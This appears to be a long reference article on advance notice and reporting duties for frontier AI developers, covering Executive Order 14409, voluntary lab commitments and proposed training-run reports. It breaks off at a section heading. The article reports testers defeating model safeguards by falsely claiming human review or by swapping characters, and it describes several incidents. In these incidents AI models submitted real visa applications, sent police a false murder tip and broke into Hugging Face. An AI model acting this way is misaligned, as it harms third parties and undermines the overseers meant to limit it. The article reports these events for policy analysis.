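# Advance notice of major decisions by frontier AI developers

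## What advance notice is, and the decisions it covers

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, advance notice means telling an outside party about a major decision before it takes effect. The debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An advance notice duty, set by law or by agreement, requires such a company to notify a named recipient before decisions such as starting a large training run, deploying a new model or replacing the company's leaders.

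Other industries have long had rules of this kind. Drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins, and inspectors work inside nuclear plants with live access to the monitoring data. But most AI rules apply only when a company releases a model to outsiders, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Since 2023, governments have tried to get information from developers sooner. That year, President Biden issued an order requiring reports on the training of very large models, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union also has a notification rule. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to show certain models to the government before release.

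### The six variables of a notice duty

People who favour advance notice may want quite different things, because a duty to give notice can vary in six ways: the decision it covers, the trigger (the event or threshold that makes a notice due), the recipient, the notice window (the time between the notice and the earliest date the decision may take effect), the content of the notice, and what the recipient may do with it.

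Suppose a law required developers to write to the British government's AI Security Institute 30 days before releasing any model that used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The letter would give the model's name, the planned release date and a summary of safety tests. The institute could comment but not delay the release, so the duty would be light. If the institute could order a postponement, it would be acting as a regulator. If the letter were due before training began, it could not include a summary of safety tests, because there would be no model to test.

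It is hard to choose what should trigger advance notice. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask whether disclosure should fall a set number of days or weeks before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a capability or risk threshold, though they concede that such a threshold may be harder to define. A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts but can measure a capability only once the model exists. Executive Order 14409 nonetheless has the government designate a "covered frontier model" by its capability in cyber operations, using a classified threshold. The law firm DWT (2026) points out that this gives officials some room to widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Outsiders can't determine the other variables with confidence either, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework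 for its reviews, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

People also disagree about the length of the window itself. A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable difference between the draft and the signed order.

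A notice can range from a single date to a technical dossier. For upcoming training runs, Kolt and colleagues envision a notice, sent only to governments, that describes the model's architecture, compute, data, training objectives and training techniques. A competent reader could learn a good deal about how to build the model from a notice this detailed, but not from a date and a compute figure alone.

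### Notice, access, approval and incident reports

Discussions of advance notice often shift to something stronger, such as review. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the order as creating a "voluntary notification and review window", which combines two separate acts. A company notifies an agency by telling it that a model is coming, but the agency can review the model only if the company hands it over or at least lets officials use it.

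Pre-release access means letting an outside body use or test a model before release. This always gives notice, because it reveals that the model exists. A developer can also give notice without access, but the recipient then has to take the developer's word. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways around the filters that written notice would not have revealed, including "universal jailbreaks" that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

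Approval means that the developer may not proceed until an authority consents. A power to block is slightly weaker because the developer may proceed when the window closes unless the authority objects, so an agency cannot stop a decision by failing to respond. Executive Order 14409 disclaims both powers, denying any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. DWT nonetheless raises the possibility that officials will use early review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. If developers cannot in practice release without consent, the arrangement is de facto licensing, even if the rules call participation voluntary.

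An incident report is due within a set time after an unplanned event, whereas advance notice is due before a date the developer has chosen. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York's gives them 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper. These reports can help prevent the next accident, but they don't give anyone the chance to prepare for a model before it is in use.

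### Three families of decision

Training matters to outsiders because nobody fully knows beforehand what a run will produce. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues write in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that potentially dangerous capabilities can emerge "unintentionally and unpredictably during training". The finished model is also a file, and anyone who steals a copy gets its abilities for a fraction of the training cost. A government that hears of a run early can arrange for testers and offer help with security.

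Decisions about use and release affect more people. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, banks, hospitals and power companies would want to repair their systems before attackers can use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies. Use inside the company is less visible but comes earlier. Kwon and Casper argue that when a company uses its best models for AI research, choices that no outsider can examine shape the pace and direction of the systems that later reach the public.

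The case for advance notice of decisions about leadership and governance is that much of AI safety depends on promises companies have written for themselves. The safety policies that Schuett and colleagues describe typically name capability thresholds, list safeguards for each, and commit the company to pause if it cannot put the safeguards in place. Management can rewrite such a policy, and new management may want to. The arrangement that the White House reached with six companies in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also relies on the companies' own structures. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for an independent board-level committee to review reports on internal controls, and that it came with no announced means of enforcement. Anyone who relies on that committee has an interest in who sits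 on it.

### One model from plan to release

A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates when its developer could give notice. The developer trains Heron on 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP a second but running at 40 per cent of that rate. The cluster therefore performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, and a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 87 days.

| Date | Event | What the developer has learned by then |
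|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Managers approve the run | Budget, chips, data, planned compute, start date |
| 1 March | Training begins | Forecasts of general ability, from smaller models |
| 3 March | Compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Whether the run is stable |
| 29 March | Compute passes 10^26 FLOP | Early test scores from a part-trained model |
| 26 May | Training ends | First full tests for dangerous capabilities |
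| 15 June | Staff begin to use Heron | How it behaves in long, real tasks |
| 1 September | Trusted partners get a preview | Faults that outsiders find |
| 1 October | Public release | How the public uses it, and misuses it |

In January the developer can tell a government how big Heron will be but almost nothing about what it will do. Even so, news of a new pre-training run (the long first phase of training) well before release is sensitive business information, as Charnock and colleagues observe. An early notice therefore carries a leak risk, the chance that its contents reach rivals, hostile states, traders or the press.

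Heron crosses 10^25 FLOP on its third day of training, with about 97 per cent of the run still to come. The EU presumes that a model above this level carries systemic risk. A duty to give notice that begins at this level is therefore close to a duty to report the start of training, whereas one that begins at 10^26 FLOP would apply a third of the way through the run. A legislator could also require notice in January, when the developer already knew the planned total.

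Test results are available by late May, but they may understate the model's abilities. Testers have to draw out latent abilities with better prompts, added tools and further training. Schuett and colleagues think this process, called elicitation, can raise measured performance significantly. Heron's developer could honestly say in a notice on 27 May that the model is harmless and still turn out to be wrong by August.

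Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, begins on 15 June. Outsiders see no sign of it because there are no customers or reviews. Staff may work with a version that has fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than any customer's version would. This stage can last a long time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public got it. Internal deployment can also start before the previous stage ends, so the order in the table is a simplification. Anthropic, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

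Some models may never be released publicly. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. These are the opinions of a small group, but if they are right, a duty to give notice that is tied to release would not cover the models that matter most.

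The last two dates in the table show how ambiguous "before release" can be. Thirty days before Heron's public release is 1 September, the day the trusted partners get it. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a model ahead of the public, often to repair its own security. Executive Order 14409 counts back from the partners' date instead, so the government would get access to Heron no earlier than 2 August. By then, the developer's staff would have been using it for seven weeks.

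Public release may happen in stages. Google has disclosed that it may move from internal testing to outside testers and then to a small portion of its users, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The Chinese company Moonshot let people use its Kimi K3 model online from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which records the case, recommends logging four milestones for each model: announcement, online access, publication of the weights, and actual deployment by particular kinds of user. Anyone writing a notice rule would have to choose which of these milestones it applies to.

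### Who might be told

Much depends on the recipient. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay impartial. Few bodies have all four qualities, and the candidates differ widely in their powers:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models for the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 the department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
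- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, does similar work for the British government. Both it and CAISI are safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents.
- The US Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Department of Commerce, runs export controls, including those on AI chips.
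- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the American states and can sue companies that break state law.
- A company's board hires and dismisses its chief executive and can ask to see anything, but it sits inside the company.
- Investors pay for the training runs. Some companies already publish roadmaps that court money for larger ones, so not every plan is a secret.
- Cloud providers rent out the chips on which many models train, and they know from their own billing how much computing a customer uses.

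Rival developers could also receive advance notice. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which developers would receive information about risks and safeguards only if they contributed some themselves, and none would see another's training plans.

### The positions and what divides them

People who want notice to stay voluntary value speed and cooperation, and they distrust anything that might become a licensing requirement. Others want a legal duty to report large training runs, so that governments learn about a model while it is still being developed. A third group would let companies release models whenever they like if they publish safety information at the same time, but its members disagree about whether the same rule should apply to internal use. Supporters of requiring approval think that notice is too weak without the power to block a decision. Amodei, Anthropic's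 chief executive, has suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, and the White House adviser David Sacks has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the exchange. Private contracts with investors, cloud providers or other developers can also require notice.

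Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. One factual question is whether recipients act differently when they hear early, and the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model bears directly on it. Others are how often confidential notices leak, who gains when they do, and how much a month's wait hurts a company that, as TechTarget observes, plans its launches months ahead around customers and competitors. Another question is which governments should hear first when a California developer sells worldwide.

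## The case for keeping notice voluntary

The Trump administration would rather have AI companies tell it about new models voluntarily than require them to by law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vice President JD Vance praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Many in the industry agree, citing speed, expertise, trust and competition with China.

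Voluntary terms can change quickly. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and by 1 August officials had finished the review framework it called for. Few legislatures could write a technical statute in two months. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, when three more companies signed up in May.

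A statute also has to define what triggers notice, and few legislators know how to measure a model's skill at breaking into computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying for the United States, has staff who know how. Under a voluntary scheme, they can revise the test whenever models improve, without going back to Congress.

The argument from trust is probably the best of the four. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards turned down, so its staff can look for dangerous abilities directly. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers got past the safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the faults. A company that expected the recipient to use its disclosures against it would have reason to send only the legal minimum. Hoefer (2026),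 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, similarly argues that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps prevent the next accident but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

Another argument for keeping notice voluntary is competition with China. In May 2026 Trump said he had refused to sign an earlier version of the order because it might "get in the way" of America's lead, as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the administration as trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the race to China.

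Competition is a stronger argument against making developers wait than against making them give notice, because a developer can send a letter to CAISI and keep training. Anyone who opposes even a bare duty to notify on competitive grounds must also assume that the duty would grow into a requirement to get permission. Many in the industry believe it would. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vance, wrote after the June order that the "same general fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory remain".

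A voluntary system has the obvious weakness that a company can leave, and may be most tempted to when it has something awkward to report. Supporters can answer that companies have selfish reasons to stay. SecureWorld points out that participants help to define what counts as safe AI, and quotes a security executive, Ronald Lewis, who thinks that taking part both signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. These incentives may be enough to keep a company participating, but they also give it a reason to prefer an undemanding process.

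### What the companies promised

Governments and developers have made six main voluntary arrangements since 2023. Only some of them involve telling a government about a model in advance.

| Date | Arrangement | Companies | What a government would learn, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven American developers at first | Information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards; no date |
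| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit | 16 at first, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Details too sensitive to publish, shared with home governments "as appropriate"; no date |
| August 2024 | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after public release |
| May 2026 | Agreements with CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access to unreleased models for tests of security and capability |
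| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Any developer that chooses to take part | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nothing in advance |

The White House commitments of 2023 were mainly about testing. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release, but they did not promise to tell the government when a release was coming. The commitments that referred to particular models applied only to ones more powerful than anything then on the market.

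At Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. A government can learn from such a framework how a company intends to make decisions, but not when it is about to make one.

The agreements of August 2024 were the first in the United States in which developers promised a government body access to the models themselves before release. The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, announced the agreements without saying how many days before release it would receive access. A developer could therefore comply by providing a model a week before launch, or perhaps a day.

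The accord of September 2026 went back to self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. All reports go to the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic called the pact "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

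### Whether they kept their word

The companies have kept many of these promises, though no law required them to. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart also published joint results from pre-release tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

But the count of 40 assessments isn't enough to judge compliance without knowing how many frontier models came out in the same period and how long before each release CAISI got access. SecureWorld also reports that every major American frontier lab now takes part in pre-release evaluations, though the five companies it names don't include Meta.

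The British record includes clearer failures. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not let the British institute do this testing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google denied breaking them. The commitments set no deadline precise enough to settle the dispute, and no one was responsible for settling it.

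The argument from trust is also weakened by CAISI's lack of a permanent basis in law and its exposure to disputes elsewhere in the government. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after White House officials raised concerns about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that designation "Orwellian". A company deciding whether to confide in CAISI must therefore consider that another part of the same government may be punishing it. A statute could at least limit who sees a notice and what they may do with it.

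### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

An earlier draft of the order was tougher. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. He signed the order less than two weeks later, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). That article and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) both report that the period of government access was cut from 90 days to 30.

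Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The other difference that BGR considered notable was that officials now had to consult the standards institute that houses CAISI through the Secretary of Commerce, not directly. Cooksey concluded that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had lost the larger dispute.

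Section 3 of the White House's text contains all the provisions on notice. It first gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. The Commerce Department, whose centre had been testing models for two years, is only one of the bodies they must consult.

Clause 3(a) puts these agencies in charge of the classified cyber test, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. A developer that hasn't seen the test can't work out its model's score, so it has to ask whether the model is covered.

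Clause 3(b)(i) of the order lets developers "engage" the government to find out whether a model under development is covered. This is the closest the order comes to advance notice, since a company that asks reveals that the model exists. But the order sets no deadline for asking, so a company could ask during training, the week before launch, or never.

Clause 3(b)(ii) provides for government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before trusted partners get it. Most accounts simplify this to 30 days before release. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes access "prior to public release", as did much of the press. BGR describes the cutoff correctly.

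If a developer gives hospitals and banks a six-week preview, and the government has the model for 30 days before that, officials first see it more than ten weeks before the public does. If there is no preview, it is unclear what the 30 days should be counted from. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that grants access for one afternoon has stayed within the clause.

Clause 3(b)(iii) lets the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help from such models. The clause also gives officials a say in who receives a valuable product first, which was one of the industry's objections to the draft.

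Clause 3(c) offers developers reassurance by disclaiming mandatory licensing. WilmerHale correctly reads the order as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of the release date. But the clause concerns only what section 3 authorises, so it doesn't affect any powers officials have under other laws. Section 5(c) also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer that felt pressured to wait could not sue on the basis of 3(c).

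Participation may therefore be less voluntary in practice than in the text of the order, as the disputes over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that same month suggested. WilmerHale also expects that the terms may spread to government contracts and procurement standards. Companies could then have to take part in order to sell to federal agencies.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had met its deadline for the framework, and it went through the document with selected companies the next day. It has not published the framework, so outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings.

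According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them, and officials from several agencies would share the work.

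The government also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more informative, because testers see something like the finished product with its safeguards in place, but it also means that officials learn about the models later. The framework started as a way to engage the government about models under development, but in practice it has become a check shortly before launch.

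One reported term could matter a lot or very little, depending on whose employees it covers. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. In that case the framework would restrict internal deployment, which earlier governance proposals had largely missed. The term might instead mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risk when officials hold a model. The second reading seems more likely, because a company that had to stop using its best model for a month would have a strong reason not to volunteer it.

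The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that such models have drawn growing interest, including from Chinese developers, although they remain less capable than the best American models. The exemption spares small companies a review they may not be able to afford. But as Nolan observes, it also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme was always unlikely to bring in Chinese companies. For American companies, the exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot take back published weights and advance warning is most useful before an irreversible step.

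Not all smaller developers have welcomed their exemption. Some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models because those would look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model, and they had little chance to ask. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the August preview generally left out smaller and open-source companies. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, champions open models, did send staff to the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

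On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have good reason to withhold parts of it, but argue that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They add that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules.

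The administration has said very little in reply. One White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The order does require secrecy for the cyber test, which is sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. None of this explains why the definition of an eligible company, or the rules for handling its data, should also be secret.

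The secrecy has alienated some of the administration's natural allies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. His charge goes beyond the known terms, which include no power to refuse. But a company that isn't allowed to read the terms can hardly be confident that the scheme is voluntary.

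### What has changed since October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 29 September he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the task force's members.

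It had a case within a week, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. In July, another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed this in late September and told the police in early October.

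The task force responded on 9 October with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the text and pointed out that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. The statement also cited no statute. It did mention a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading labs, apparently the accord of 29 September, and called on all companies to "honor their obligations".

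If that is what the officials meant, a document that Trump had called "morally binding", and that created no new regulatory requirements, had become a source of obligations in ten days. The episode makes Cooksey's fear about voluntary systems look better founded, but it also weakens the case for relying on them. When something went wrong, an administration that strongly preferred voluntary terms found them inadequate and used mandatory language with no law behind it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

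The task force then took milder steps. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, was assigned to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

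The next day three agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, without instructions, that compromise the measures meant to limit it or keep humans in charge, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Developers can also report near misses. These reports can inform the government about events inside a lab before release, which a notice tied to public release does not cover.

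By November the task force was again discussing how to encourage reporting. On 12 November it discussed standards for developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters. It also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, if *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, is right. That would be the argument from trust again, that people report more when they risk less by doing so.

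Legal duties have not obviously done better than voluntary disclosure at bringing incidents to light. The research group GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the AI developers themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Californian officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that the mandatory regimes need improving. A defender of voluntary notice could fairly reply that a badly designed legal duty brings less to light than a willing company discloses on its own.

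According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), as of 30 November American developers still decided for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Even if officials find a way to enforce the October demand, it covers only incidents that have already happened. The task force has not asked American developers to notify it before they begin their largest training runs or start using new models internally.

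## The case for a legal duty to report training runs

Supporters of a legal duty want to close the gap that the task force left. A law could require developers to report a large training run while it is still planned or under way, which would give officials months to prepare.

### The argument for early reports

Without a legal duty to report, governments depend heavily on what developers publish, and developers tend to publish late. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviewed the legal and voluntary arrangements of the time and found that information about capabilities often arrived only when a model was deployed. Anthropic released Claude 3 and its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, on the same day. OpenAI made GPT-4o available on 14 May 2024 and published the equivalent document on 8 August, twelve weeks later.

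CAISI's testing agreements have since improved matters for the companies that signed them, but other companies owe the government nothing.

A legal duty is practical because developers plan large runs well in advance. To reserve chips, electricity and staff, they have to estimate how much compute a run will take. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute appeals to regulators because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. Compute is also easy to measure. If developers and cloud providers both had to report it, which is one of the options in the paper, officials could check one figure against the other.

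Reporting would cost little compared with the training run itself. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If staff time costs $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million. Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, uses 100,000 chips for 87 days, or about 209 million chip-hours, which would cost $418 million at $2 an hour. The whole industry's annual reporting would therefore cost less than 0.3 per cent as much as that one run. The department's estimate covers only the paperwork, though, and developers probably worry more about leaks.

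Some companies already cooperate, but Kolt and colleagues point out that a developer may be reluctant to accept the business risks of reporting without assurance that its competitors will do the same. A law provides that assurance, at least within one country, and can punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. As a voluntary substitute, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. The deposit might keep members honest, but companies could still decline to join.

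### What developers would report, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would let independent experts and participating developers see information about risks and safeguards, but would show training plans only to governments.

Kolt and colleagues give examples of what a government might want to know about a training run. For cybersecurity, they list the training datasets, the hardware, the cloud providers and the physical locations of the data centres. For biology, they list all the biological data used in training and any methods for improving particular biological abilities. A government could use the biological details to judge whether a run was likely to produce a model that helps people design pathogens, which it could not do from a FLOP count alone. Because a hostile intelligence service would want the same information, Kolt and colleagues suggest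 that developers might share the most dangerous details with some agencies and not others.

The line between what governments learn and what rivals learn is hard to draw. For example, knowing how to make a model follow instructions safely helps other developers reduce risk but also build a better product. Kolt and colleagues do not specify exactly where the line should be.

They also warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that disclosures could expose companies to lawsuits. They propose dealing with the lawsuits through safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability arising from its reports. Deterrence is a much smaller problem for reports of training runs, because a developer has to know how much compute it plans to buy and can't avoid the duty by choosing not to find out.

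### The American rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came close to this proposal. Section 4.2 of the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. These were broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

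Companies had to report any ongoing or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and capacity. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

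In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system. A company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company with no more large runs to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop sending notices.

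This two-step design has an advantage over a single detailed dossier because the first message could be very short, and sensitive details would follow only in the form and manner that BIS prescribed. The proposal did not require the company to wait for a reply before it started training.

But the fixed quarterly dates would have made the amount of warning vary erratically. Heron's managers approved its run on 10 January, so the notice would have been due on 15 January, 45 days before training began. If they had first planned the run on 20 January, the next deadline would have been 15 April. By then Heron would have been training for 45 days and would have passed 10^26 FLOP more than two weeks earlier. A deadline tied to each run's start date would have avoided this.

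Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to require an up-to-date overview of safety and security practices in each quarterly report. It also wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it, which would have added incident reporting to advance notice.

### Whether anyone filed a report

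At least some companies gave the government information under the order. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models, and the notice refers to "companies that completed the survey". According to a White House fact sheet from the same month, preserved by The American Presidency Project, agencies had used their legal powers to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

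The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the exercise a "pilot survey", which sounds more modest. Neither the press release nor the proposal names the companies or gives their number, so it is unclear whether any company told the government about a particular run before it began. There may have been few runs to report. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the order's minimum compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

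The quarterly reports never started. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which used a mid-November copy of the proposal, still listed it as unfinished. Trump rescinded the order two months later. The American case shows that a government can compel developers to answer questions about training, but provides almost no evidence of what officials would do with regular reports.

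### The president's authority

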